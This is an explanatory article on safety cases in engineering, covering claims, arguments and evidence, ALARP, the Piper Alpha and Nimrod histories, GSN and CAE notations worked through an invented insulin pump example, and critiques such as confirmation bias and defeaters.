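# Safety cases in engineering: how structured safety arguments are written, tested and applied to AI

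## What a safety case is and who has to write one

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Organisations write safety cases for things they build or run that can kill people, such as nuclear power stations, oil platforms, railway signalling, warships and drug pumps. A regulator or customer usually reads the case before deciding whether the system may operate, and the people who run the system should use the case too. Engineers call the same kind of document an assurance case when it concerns security or reliability.

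Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, points out that nobody can achieve absolute safety, so "acceptably safe" means safe enough by a stated standard of tolerable risk. A safety case also has to specify the system's use and environment. Almost anything is dangerous if someone misuses it (Kelly's example is a house brick), so without that context the safety claim is too vague to defend. The "system" can be a network of pipes, a piece of software or a set of operating procedures.

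Engineers also use "safety case" to mean two different things. *Introduction to Safety Cases* (Kelly, 2011) uses the term only for the whole justification, including every test report and design record behind it, and calls the document that summarises it the safety case report. A company can have a long report but no safety case if the report's contents don't form an argument.

### Claims, argument and evidence

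A safety case consists of a claim, evidence and an argument. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear safety regulator, illustrates these with reactor fuel in its June 2026 guide for inspectors, *Safety cases*. The claim is a statement that is either true or false, in this example that the fuel keeps its radioactive products sealed in, both in normal running and in the faults that designers anticipate. The evidence includes engineering calculations, test results, operating records and reports validating the computer codes. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. It might include the reasons why test results from sample fuel rods apply to rods that have spent years in a reactor.

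A full safety case branches down from one top claim, through the smaller claims that support it, to many items of evidence. Engineers can draw this structure in two diagram notations, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells its inspectors not to insist on either.

Writers of safety cases tend to neglect the argument. Kelly describes cases with hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams of how component failures combine to cause an accident) and very little on how they relate to the safety objectives, so the reader has to guess. He calls this common based on his own reviewing experience, which he checked in discussion with other practitioners. He did not count cases, but the complaint recurs throughout the field.

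### Hazards, ALARP and rules that set goals

A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to harm. If an infusion pump starts feeding too much medicine into a patient's vein, that is a hazard, and any resulting injury is the harm. The distinction is useful because an alarm or a cut-off valve can act after the hazard arises but before the patient is injured.

Engineers can nearly always reduce a risk further, so the writer of a safety case needs to know when the risk is low enough. In Britain the standard is ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", shorthand for a duty in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. The operator must keep reducing risk until the cost of the next reduction would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. If a £5,000 valve would halve the chance of a lethal leak, the operator has to fit it. If the only way to reduce the remaining risk is then a £50 million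 rebuild that would lower it slightly, the operator can probably stop, and the safety case should record why.

Numerical limits supplement this test but do not replace it. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, repeats figures from older British guidance. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 is unacceptable for a worker, and above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. Below 1 in a million, the risk is broadly acceptable for both. ONR's risk framework has no legal status of its own, and the operator of a plant comfortably inside the limits must still make any improvement that is reasonably practicable. An old plant that exceeds a limit may sometimes keep running if its operator can show that no reasonably practicable short-term improvement remains and has a plan to reduce the risk.

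ALARP is an example of goal-based regulation, which sets the safety outcome and leaves the operator to show how to reach it, whereas prescriptive rules specify the design. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) gives an example of a prescriptive rule. In 1862 a pumping-engine beam broke at Hartley Colliery and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Britain then required every coal seam to have at least two shafts or outlets. A goal-based rule would have required the mine owner to ensure that miners could breathe and get out if a shaft was blocked, and to demonstrate this.

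Prescriptive rules have a better safety record than their critics sometimes acknowledge. Rushby reports that British boiler explosions killed 636 people in the decade from 1866 and 185 in the decade from 1886, even though working pressures had risen steeply. The decline was credited to better design, operation and technology, which inspection laws and engineering codes had helped to spread. Airliner software is a modern example. Manufacturers mostly follow DO-178C, a guideline with 71 objectives for the most critical software, and as of 2015 Rushby knew of no serious aircraft incident that investigators had traced to faulty software as such.

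The weakness of prescriptive rules is that they are based on past accidents. They work well when a new system resembles earlier ones, but nobody can say how well they work when it doesn't. This is the main argument for goal-based rules, and it gets stronger the more novel the system is.

### From Windscale to Piper Alpha

Sources disagree about when safety cases began, largely because they date different things. Kelly traces the idea to the reactor fire at Windscale, in north-west England, in the late 1950s. Rushby also says the British nuclear industry used safety cases for design after that fire, which he dates to 1957, but adds that legislation did not require them until 1965.

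Those early cases were narratives about a design and the reasons for it. In the late 1970s, Britain was considering an American reactor type that relied more on computers, including for emergency shutdown, and engineers found no good way to fit computers into the narrative. They solved this by requiring an explicit argument showing how the evidence met the safety goals. The modern structured case developed from that requirement.

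Other industries came to safety cases by a different route. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals. The Health and Safety at Work Act followed in 1974. That same year an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people, and Britain's new Health and Safety Executive drafted rules that would have required hazardous sites to write something very like a safety case. Before the rules took effect, an accident at Seveso in Italy released a large quantity of dioxin. The European Community then built on the British draft and required such sites to produce a "safety report".

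Offshore oil was slower to change. On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. According to Rushby, offshore safety still relied on a "permit to work" approach that predated Robens, in which written permits authorise particular hazardous jobs. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry and reported in November 1990. In Kelly's reading, the industry knew about safety and had standards for it, but the designers and operators had failed to show that they had considered it systematically and thoroughly. An operator can comply with every rule on a list without considering how the platform as a whole might kill its crew, and a regulator who checks the same list won't consider it either.

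Cullen endorsed the Robens approach and recommended goal-based safety cases, which require the operator to show that its installation is safe. The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations followed in 1992. Rushby notes that reportable accidents in the British offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence for safety cases, because a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effect from that of any other changes the industry made after the 167 deaths.

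### The regimes compared

The regimes differ in how firmly they require a case, and several of the best-known documents are out of date.

In British nuclear power, a standard site licence condition requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judge the case against the Safety Assessment Principles. The current edition dates from 2014 and was last revised in January 2020. Its replacement is expected in December 2026, according to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). The June 2026 guide has already replaced two older guides, TAG-050 and TAG-051, without fundamentally changing the standard ONR expects.

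*The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* replaced the 1992 regulations, and regulations from 2015 now cover installations outside internal waters. Railways had their own safety case regulations from 1994. In 2006, Britain replaced them with a system of safety certificates and authorisations, and the industry has stopped maintaining the Yellow Book, its older guide to engineering safety. The European standard EN 50129 still requires safety cases for railway signalling, and EN 50126 sets out the wider safety process.

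For defence, Kelly quotes Defence Standard 00-56 of 1996, on safety management, and 00-55 of 1997, on software. Later issues have superseded both, so a writer citing a clause needs the current issue. Rushby reported in 2015 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required a safety case with premarket submissions for infusion pumps. Civil aircraft are an exception, because manufacturers normally show compliance with guidelines instead. DO-178C mentions an assurance case only as one way to justify an alternative method.

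| Regime and basis | Who writes the case | Who judges it | What the top claim must show | When it must change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, Britain: site licence, as ONR explains it | The licensee | ONR | The facility is safe at this stage of its life and risks are ALARP | After modifications or new findings; full review normally at least every ten years |
| Offshore oil and gas, Britain: safety case regulations | The operator or owner | Health and Safety Executive | The operator controls the risks of a major accident | After a material change, and at periodic reviews |
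| Rail signalling: EN 50129 | The supplier | The safety authority, after independent assessment | The signalling system meets its safety requirements | When the system or its application changes |
| Air traffic: Eurocontrol's 2006 manual | The service provider | The national regulator, in Britain the Civil Aviation Authority | The service, or a change to it, is acceptably safe | When the service changes or an assumption fails |
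| Civil aircraft, US: federal rules, as Rushby describes them | The manufacturer, usually as evidence of compliance | Federal Aviation Administration | Catastrophic failures are extremely improbable and no single failure causes one | At certification of a new type or a significant design change |
| Defence, Britain: Standards 00-55 and 00-56, as Kelly quotes them | The developer | The Ministry of Defence as customer, and its regulators | The system is safe for a given application and environment | At preliminary, interim and operational stages |
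| Infusion pumps, US: premarket submission, as Rushby reports it | The manufacturer | FDA | The pump is safe for its intended use | When a significant change calls for a new submission |

### What the differences amount to

Safety cases vary most in scope. A nuclear case may cover a whole site, one building or a single modification, and ONR expects the operator of a site with many facilities to show that its safety cases fit together. A software case under the 1997 defence standard covers only whether the software meets, or will meet, the safety parts of its specification. A system can still be dangerous when its software meets its specification, because the specification may be wrong. Rushby notes that investigators have traced some aircraft incidents to faulty requirements for systems that software implements, which are outside the scope of DO-178C. Anyone judging a narrow case therefore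 has to find out which other document covers the hazards it leaves out, and whether the two documents leave a gap between them.

Starting a safety case early costs little and can prevent expensive redesigns. Kelly describes a treatment plant that British Nuclear Fuels planned at Sellafield. The designers gave the safety department a firm proposal, and the department found hazards serious enough to rule out a convincing case. They redesigned the plant at great expense, again without considering the safety case, and the safety department found different problems. They reached an acceptable design only at the third redesign, once the safety case had become part of the design requirements. Kelly remarks that few practitioners will publicise such failures, so it is hard to know how typical this plant was. It is easy to believe that starting late causes such problems, though, because the team then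 has to defend whatever design it inherits, and may rely on probability estimates where a physical safeguard would have been more convincing.

The staged approach in the defence standards addresses this problem. A preliminary case comes after the first review of requirements, an interim one after the initial design, and an operational one just before service. The preliminary case is mostly promises, since there isn't yet a detailed design to test, but it lets the customer object to the planned argument while it is still easy to change. The Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* recommends sketching the argument early with assumptions in the gaps, then replacing them as tests and analyses come in. Civil nuclear projects also tie the case to physical milestones. For the Sizewell B power station, the operator presented cases before first loading fuel, before first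 generating power and before exporting power to the grid.

The regulator's role varies between industries. Offshore, the Health and Safety Executive must accept the case before the installation can operate. The FDA reviews a pump before it goes on sale. ONR has more flexibility. It assesses cases by sampling them in proportion to the risk, so it does not check every page, and it can withhold permission for particular steps. Licensees also write powers for the regulator into their own site arrangements, which ONR calls "derived powers". The Defence Safety Authority's *Defence Nuclear Safety Regulations of the Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2021) says that Britain's defence nuclear regulator authorises specific posts to carry out activities and checks compliance by inspection and assessment. None of these arrangements moves responsibility for safety to the regulator. In the nuclear regime it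 stays with the licensee, who cannot delegate it.

An approval requirement of this kind gives operators a reason to write safety cases to satisfy the regulator. In his speech *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013), the judge who led the Nimrod Review into the loss of a British military aircraft, cites Lord Cullen's view that safety cases should aid thinking and are not an end in themselves. ONR evidently thinks the problem persists. Its *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) presents the new guide as a way to make cases working documents that operators use, as originally intended, after a government-commissioned taskforce called for a fundamental reset. The reset also serves the government's aim of building nuclear plants faster and more cheaply, so shorter cases alone won't show that operators have started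 using them.

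## Writing the argument in GSN or CAE

Tim Kelly's doctoral thesis at the University of York, *Arguing Safety* (1998), aimed to correct the neglect of the argument in safety cases. Unclear prose was part of the problem, and Kelly later published a passage from a real industrial safety case as an example. The passage starts with warning-related hazards, carries forward some assumptions from another document, moves on to hazard 17 in a different document, and only then mentions that test operation will need operating limits while engineers gather more data. Kelly accepts that well-organised prose can work, but his main worry about free text is that the developers, assessors and regulator may each understand the argument differently.

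Both of the main notations draw on the model of argument that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin described in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Suppose an engineer claims that a safety device is reliable. The grounds for the claim are facts, such as the device's test results. The warrant is the general rule that leads from the facts to the claim, here that a device which works in realistic tests will also work in service. The backing is the reason to trust that rule, such as a study showing that the tests were realistic. Prose safety cases usually include the claim and the grounds but leave out the warrant.

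### The elements of GSN

York researchers devised Goal Structuring Notation in the early 1990s, and a volunteer group in the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) now maintains it. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (Version 3, 2021) sets out the rules and is apparently still the latest version.

A GSN diagram, or goal structure, has six core elements. A goal is a rectangle containing one claim. A solution is a circle that refers to an item of evidence. A strategy is a parallelogram that describes how a group of goals supports the goal above them. Context gives a definition or points to a document that readers need to interpret a claim. An assumption is a statement that the writer relies on without supporting it. A justification explains why the writer made a choice, such as picking a particular numerical target.

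Two kinds of arrow connect these elements. SupportedBy, with a solid arrowhead, runs from a goal to the goals, strategies or solutions beneath it. InContextOf, with a hollow arrowhead, links a goal or strategy to its context, assumptions and justifications. The arrows must not form loops, because a claim in a loop would support itself.

When a writer places two goals under a third, they assert that if both are true, the third is too. The diagram doesn't prove this, so a tidy one can still contain a terrible argument. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* that GSN also doesn't normally provide a way to work out how much confidence the top claim deserves.

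### Six steps for an insulin pump

The example here is an invented insulin pump that a patient wears at home. A controller runs the motor that pushes insulin under the skin. Too much insulin can kill, so the pump also has a separate cut-off that measures the flow and stops the motor if the dose goes over a limit. SCSC gives a six-step method, taken largely from Kelly's thesis, for building the argument.

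The writer starts by identifying the top goal, that the pump is acceptably safe for home use. "The pump has a protective cut-off" would be a poor top goal, because readers need to know that the risk is low before they learn how the designers lowered it. SCSC calls this mistake "jumping ahead".

Step two is to define the basis of the goal. "The pump" needs a design document with an issue number, and "home use" needs a definition. "Acceptably safe" can stay undefined for now, since the writer will define it in the argument below the goal.

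In step three the writer chooses a strategy by asking what would convince the reader. For the pump, the strategy is to argue hazard by hazard. SCSC compares a strategy to the note a mathematician writes between two lines of algebra, such as "divide both sides by y". Dividing by y is valid only if y isn't zero, and the writer should catch conditions of this kind in step four, which defines the basis of the strategy. The pump strategy relies on a log of identified hazards, and on the assumption that the log is complete.

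In step five, the writer turns the strategy into goals, one for each hazard, and repeats the process for each goal. Once a claim is basic enough for evidence to support it directly, the writer attaches a solution in step six.

A GSN or CAE argument is normally drawn as a diagram, but an indented list can hold the same content. Holloway, a NASA researcher, has proposed five text-based notations for people who find words easier than pictures. In the list below, "undeveloped" marks a goal that still needs support.

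- G1, goal: The pump is acceptably safe for home use
  - C1, context: Pump design specification, issue 3
  - C2, context: "Home use" means use by trained adults outside hospital
  - S1, strategy: Argument over each identified hazard
    - C3, context: Hazard log, issue 5
    - A1, assumption: The hazard log contains every credible hazard
    - G2, goal: The risk from over-infusion is acceptably low
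      - C4, context: "Over-infusion" means a dose above the limit that the clinician sets
      - G5, goal: The pump over-infuses at most once in 100,000 years of use
        - J1, justification: The manufacturer's clinical panel judged this rate acceptable
        - S2, strategy: Argument by multiplying the rate of demands by the chance that the cut-off fails
          - G6, goal: Without the cut-off, the pump would over-infuse at most once in 100 years of use (undeveloped)
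          - G7, goal: The protective cut-off fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands
            - G9, goal: The cut-off stopped the flow in all 5,000 simulated demands
              - Sn1, solution: Cut-off test record, section 4
            - G10, goal: The simulated demands match those that arise in home use
              - Sn2, solution: Review of test conditions, section 2
          - G8, goal: No single fault can both cause an over-infusion and disable the cut-off (undeveloped)
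    - G3, goal: The risk from under-infusion is acceptably low (undeveloped)
    - G4, goal: The risk from infection is acceptably low (undeveloped)

A "demand" is an occasion when the cut-off has to act. Years of use are added up across pumps, so a hundred pumps running for one year make 100 years of use. If demands arise once in 100 years of use and the cut-off fails on 1 in 1,000 of them, an over-infusion goes unstopped once in 100,000 years of use. This calculation is valid only if the 1 in 1,000 figure holds for the faults that occur in practice. The argument needs G8 because a failing battery might make the controller malfunction and disable the cut-off at the same moment.

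SCSC recommends that the goal directly above a solution assert exactly what the evidence shows. G9 is therefore limited to the 5,000 tests, and the solution points to one section of the record so a reviewer doesn't have to search the whole document. The diagram doesn't show whether 5,000 clean tests justify a claim of 1 in 1,000, which is a statistical question.

Writers often get most of the way down the argument and then find that the evidence is too weak. SCSC advises weakening the lowest claim until the evidence supports it, then working back up. If the tests justified only 1 failure in 500 demands, the rate in G5 would become once in 50,000 years. The clinical panel would have to reconsider the target, and G2 might fail.

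A team that already has test reports can build the argument from the bottom up by asking what each report demonstrates. SCSC recommends this only for experienced writers and warns against stretching evidence to fit goals it doesn't directly address.

### What a context box means

Critics find GSN's context element ambiguous, and C2 in the pump argument shows why. A reader could take "use by trained adults" as a definition, as a limit on the safety claim (the argument doesn't cover use by children), or as a claim that every user will be trained. The third reading would need evidence, and the tree contains none.

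Leaving context out is worse. Kelly and McDermid note in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* that older safety cases often treated context as assumed knowledge and left assumptions implicit, so engineers could easily miss the effect of a later change.

Version 3 of the standard resolves part of the problem. SCSC now specifies that context defines or limits the scope of a claim and applies to the whole argument beneath it, which must not contradict that context. Evidence belongs in a solution, so attaching a fault tree as context to a claim about failure rates is an error. The statement "System has no common mode failures" (failures in which one cause disables several parts) should be an assumption, so that readers can see it is unsupported.

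But SCSC still uses the same shape for a reference to a document and for a full statement, and still treats a contextual statement as an assertion. A writer can avoid most of the ambiguity by using context only for documents and definitions, and writing anything that could be false as a goal. In the pump argument, that means adding a goal that only trained adults will receive the pump.

### Errors in writing goal structures

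A "leap of faith" is a gap between two claims, or between a claim and its evidence, that is too wide for the reader to follow. If the writer put the cut-off test record directly under "the pump is acceptably safe", readers would have to guess at the argument, as they did with Kelly's prose cases. SCSC recommends adding intermediate goals to fill the gap.

Other errors hide claims where nobody will support them. An "essay in the box" packs several claims into one element. A "load-bearing" strategy contains a claim of its own. For example, if S2 read "argument by multiplying two independent rates", it would assume the independence that G8 is supposed to establish. SCSC's test is to remove every strategy and check that the logic of the argument is unaffected.

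Ambiguous wording also causes problems. SCSC counts at least five correct readings of the claim "System functional software requirements development is acceptably safe". A word can also change meaning between levels of the argument. "Software" might cover everything in the pump at the top level but only the application program further down, which leaves out any argument that the operating system is safe. Vague words such as "appropriate" and "timely" need verifiable definitions. SCSC drew this list from practical experience and doesn't report how common each error is.

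### The same branch in CAE

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), named for its three elements, comes from Adelard, a London consultancy. *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop, 1998) described an early version. The main difference from GSN is that a CAE writer puts an argument between each claim and whatever supports it, while a GSN writer may leave out a strategy when the step seems obvious.

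Adelard later identified five standard kinds of step, which it calls building blocks:

- Decomposition splits a claim about a whole into claims about its parts.
- Substitution swaps a claim about one thing for a claim about an equivalent thing, such as a test unit for the product on sale.
- Concretion replaces a vague claim with a precise one.
- Calculation works out one value from others.
- Evidence incorporation attaches evidence to a claim that it directly supports.

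Each block also has a side-claim, which states why the step is valid and may need support of its own. Here is the over-infusion branch again:

| Claim | Building block | What supports the claim | Side-claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pump is acceptably safe for home use | Decomposition | One claim for each hazard, including over-infusion | The hazard log is complete, and the hazards' combined risk is acceptable if each risk is |
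| The risk from over-infusion is acceptably low | Concretion | The pump over-infuses at most once in 100,000 years of use | Patients' doctors would accept this rate |
| The pump over-infuses at most once in 100,000 years of use | Calculation | Demands arise at most once in 100 years, and the cut-off fails on at most 1 in 1,000 | No single fault causes a demand and disables the cut-off |
| The cut-off fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands at home | Substitution | The cut-off fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands on the test bench | Bench units and test conditions match those in homes |
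| The cut-off fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands on the test bench | Calculation | The cut-off stopped the flow in all 5,000 tests | The statistical method suits these tests |
| The cut-off stopped the flow in all 5,000 tests | Evidence incorporation | Cut-off test record, section 4 | The record is complete and accurate |

The CAE version exposes two gaps in the GSN version. The GSN tree contains no claim about total risk, even though ten hazards that each pose a barely acceptable risk could add up to an unacceptable one. It also goes from 5,000 clean tests to 1 in 1,000 with no mention of statistics. A careful GSN writer could have filled both gaps, but nothing in core GSN prompts them to. CAE, however, has no separate symbols for context and assumptions, so design issue numbers and the definition of "home use" tend to end up in the accompanying text, where readers can overlook them.

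GSN therefore suits a large case in which many people must agree on scope, documents and assumptions. CAE suits an argument in which the reasoning is the hard part, such as one that derives a probability from test results. A team with simpler needs could use claim trees, which the Ministry of Defence describes as a simplified version of GSN.

Familiarity probably determines the choice between GSN and CAE more often than any of this, and it favours GSN, which *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes as the most commonly used notation. Kelly's early examples include the Eurofighter's avionics, submarine propulsion and London Underground's Jubilee Line extension. He reports that companies using GSN understood their arguments better and agreed on them sooner, but he gives no measurements, and he helped to develop the notation.

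### Patterns

By the mid-1990s safety cases were getting bigger and more expensive, as Wilson, Kelly and McDermid observed in *Safety Case Development*. One way to save effort is to reuse an argument that has worked before, and engineers were already doing this by copying text from old projects. Kelly and McDermid explain in *Safety Case Patterns* that this is dangerous because the new system may break an assumption that held for the old one. Also, if the original argument was faulty, nobody knows which later cases contain a copy.

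Their alternative is the pattern, an argument template with blanks to fill in. In one of their examples, the writer must support "{System X} is safe" with two claims: that each of its safety-related functions is safe, and that the functions don't interact or their interactions aren't hazardous. A writer in a hurry could easily forget the second claim, so the pattern helps even someone who could have built the rest unaided. Each pattern should come with notes on its purpose, where it applies and what work remains after someone has used it.

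Even a well-documented pattern can mislead. Kelly and McDermid's 1997 pattern for ALARP arguments sorts risks into intolerable, tolerable and negligible. For each tolerable risk, the writer must show that the hazard is unavoidable given the system's benefits, that the designers have taken measures to reduce the risk, and that reducing it further would be disproportionately expensive. For a negligible risk, the writer only has to show that it is negligible. Britain's nuclear regulator expects more, because the ALARP duty still applies to risks inside the numerical limits. A nuclear operator that used the pattern unchanged could produce an argument that looked complete but left out part of the operator's duty.

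Version 3 of the GSN standard tightened the rules on documenting patterns, according to SCSC's summary of the changes, *Goal Structuring Notation Standard* (2021). It also introduced templates, which pair a fragment of argument with a table of values to insert. A template can replace pages of near-identical diagrams, but a blank cell in the table may mean either "not applicable" or that a value was left out by mistake.

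### Modules

Splitting an argument into modules also makes a large case easier to manage, especially when several companies build the system. Suppose a supplier makes the pump's cut-off and writes the argument for it. The manufacturer's diagram then contains an "away goal", which repeats the supplier's claim of 1 failure in 1,000 demands and names the module that supports it. The supplier publishes an interface listing the claims it offers, the context they depend on and any support it needs from other modules. It can keep the rest of its argument private to protect trade secrets, but the manufacturer then has to rely on the number without seeing the reasoning behind it.

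Mismatched context is the main danger. SCSC gives the example of a system that must have a property seven days a week, supported by a module whose argument covers only Monday to Friday. In the pump, the supplier's figure might apply only while the battery is above 20% charge, and patients will sometimes let the charge fall below that. Both companies' arguments could then be sound while the combined argument is wrong.

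SCSC's answer is a "contract" between modules, in which someone matches each claim that needs support to a claim that provides it and checks that their contexts agree. SCSC concedes that working out which context matters in a complex system is extremely difficult. The contract also needs an owner who looks for hazards between the modules. Neither the controller team nor the cut-off supplier would naturally take charge of G8, the claim that no single fault defeats both parts.

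### Standards and drawing tools

Teams that want a standard independent of both notations can use ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, which covers the structure and content of assurance cases. The second edition is ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (November 2022). The Object Management Group, an industry standards body, publishes the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), a common data model for exchanging cases between tools. SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM* specifies how to translate arguments between GSN and SACM. Editing tools include Adelard's ASCE, NASA's AdvoCATE and D-Case, which comes from a Japanese research project on dependable systems. For small jobs, gsn2x's *Basic usage* describes a program that draws a GSN diagram from a text file and can also check the file. Software can find loops and unsupported goals, but someone who knows insulin pumps still has to judge whether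 the bench tests resemble home use.

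## Testing a safety case and recognising a bad one

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. The Nimrod already had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a carefully prepared one would have prevented the accident.

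Three organisations shared the blame, according to the Review's executive summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the case and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team the third, while the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

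BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, which was both, concerned fire from the cross-feed duct, a pipe that carried very hot air through a bay where fuel could collect. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards it had left open. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports, and the project team later rated H73 "tolerable".

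The case also contained errors that anyone who flew or maintained Nimrods could have corrected. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, from the regulator that Britain set up after the Review, describes several. BAE Systems and the project team believed the bay had a fire detection and suppression system, but it had none. They thought crews used the duct only to start the engines, but it was in use throughout the flight to supply extra air conditioning. They put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, although the fleet was having 30 such leaks a year in 1988.

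Quite possibly, nothing on XV230 broke. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel most likely overflowed from a valve that was working as designed, so an analysis that looked only for failed parts would have missed the hazard.

All this rested on an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. But the manufacturer did not fit the permanent air-to-air refuelling system until about 1989, and the RAF flew the aircraft much harder from the late 1990s. Much of the 30-year record therefore came from an aircraft with a different design and a lighter workload.

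### Signs of a bad case

Haddon-Cave found a dozen shortcomings in military safety cases generally, and described them again to the nuclear industry in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). The table groups them under four causes. Several of the signs come from a list of common faults in a guide for inspectors that the Office for Nuclear Regulation has since replaced.

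| Cause | Haddon-Cave's shortcomings | What a reviewer would see |
|---|---|---|
| The authors are trying to justify an invoice | Excessive length; obscure language; disproportionate cost; major hazards lost among minor ones | The summary doesn't identify the worst hazards, and much of the text repeats other documents |
| The authors don't know the system | Routine outsourcing; too little input from operators and maintainers | Crews spot factual errors, or have never heard of the case |
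| The case describes the original design | "Archaeology" in decades-old documents; no allowance for ageing; no updates after approval | Recent modifications, leaks and incidents are missing |
| The authors assume the system is safe | Writing only for compliance; setting out to confirm safety; audits that check only the process | Expert judgement always favours the system, and difficult problems go into an action plan without firm dates |

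ONR also warned about assumptions that are later treated as facts. An early chapter might assume that two safety systems are far enough apart to survive the same fire, and a later chapter might rely on this as if someone had checked it. A reviewer can catch the error by tracing each assumption forward through the case.

These complaints weren't new. Lord Cullen had heard similar ones at his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector told him that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Tim Kelly, whose thesis shaped GSN, described seven traps in his 2008 article "Are Safety Cases Working?":

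- **The apologetic safety case.** The team starts after fixing the design, then makes excuses for its faults because a redesign would cost too much.
- **The document-centric view.** The team aims to produce a document and forgets the argument. Kelly considered this the biggest trap.
- **The approximation to the truth.** A diagram asserts that the designers have dealt with every hazard and cites the hazard log, where the picture is messier.
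- **The prescriptive safety case.** The authors work through a standard clause by clause, or copy the structure of earlier cases.
- **Shelf-ware.** Nobody opens the case again after approval.
- **An imbalance of skills.** The developer can build an argument, but the reviewer can't challenge it.
- **The illusion of pictures.** A big, colourful diagram makes everyone overconfident.

### Haddon-Cave's remedies

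Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted the Ministry of Defence to keep them. He recommended that the armed forces or their regulator write them in-house, with a major role for front-line crews. He proposed renaming them "Risk Cases" as a reminder that their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. He said they should be Succinct, Home-grown, Accessible, Proportionate, Easy to understand and Document-lite, which he abbreviated to SHAPED.

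The Ministry refused to change the name because it expected confusion. It accepted the SHAPED principles and, with qualifications, the move in-house, although manufacturers would still supply the initial design safety case. It's unclear how much changed. *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, the External Audit Panel's review of the new Military Aviation Authority (MAA) up to 2012, records that the panel didn't examine in detail whether safety cases had become slimmer. The MAA later acknowledged that military safety cases were too often just collections of evidence, with no coherent argument linking the evidence to the safety claim.

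### The objection from confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the method itself is partly to blame. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), she objects that arguing for safety invites confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe will notice supporting evidence and discount the rest. She would have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write.

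The Nimrod case fits this objection well, but people draw opposite lessons from it. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* uses it to illustrate a "paperwork culture", where employees write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to achieve it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* cites Haddon-Cave's finding that a properly prepared case would have saved the aircraft as support for safety cases. The disagreement is about whether the same team would have looked harder for hazards under another method. That seems doubtful for the Nimrod, because people who thought the aircraft was "safe anyway" would probably have done a poor hazard analysis too.

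A reviewer can look for specific errors of reasoning. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues drew on general logic and on real safety arguments to sort fallacies into eight categories:

- circular reasoning
- diversionary arguments
- fallacious appeals, for example to common practice
- mathematical fallacies, such as relying on an unrepresentative sample
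- unsupported assertions
- anecdotal arguments
- omission of key evidence
- linguistic fallacies, such as using one word in two senses

"Safe anyway" is an argument from ignorance, which belongs under unsupported assertions. People concluded that this kind of fire wouldn't happen because nobody had seen one yet. The taxonomy is less useful for catching false facts. A reviewer who knew only logic would have accepted the claim about the fire suppression system, but a mechanic would have known the bay didn't have one.

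### Putting the doubts in the case

If authors tend to ignore reasons they might be wrong, they can be required to write those reasons down. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method for this in *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015). They call a specific reason for doubt a defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence. An undercutting defeater is a reason the claim might be false even if the evidence is sound.

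Take the claim that the insulin pump's cut-off fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, supported by 5,000 successful tests:

| Defeater | Example | How the team could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | Insulin deposits jam the flow sensor after a few weeks of wear, so the cut-off fails more often than claimed | Examine and test worn pumps |
| Undermining | The test rig recorded a success when the cut-off sent its stop signal, even if insulin kept flowing | Repeat the tests with a separate flow meter |
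| Undercutting | Every test used a full battery, so the cut-off might still fail on a low one | Test across the whole range of battery charge |

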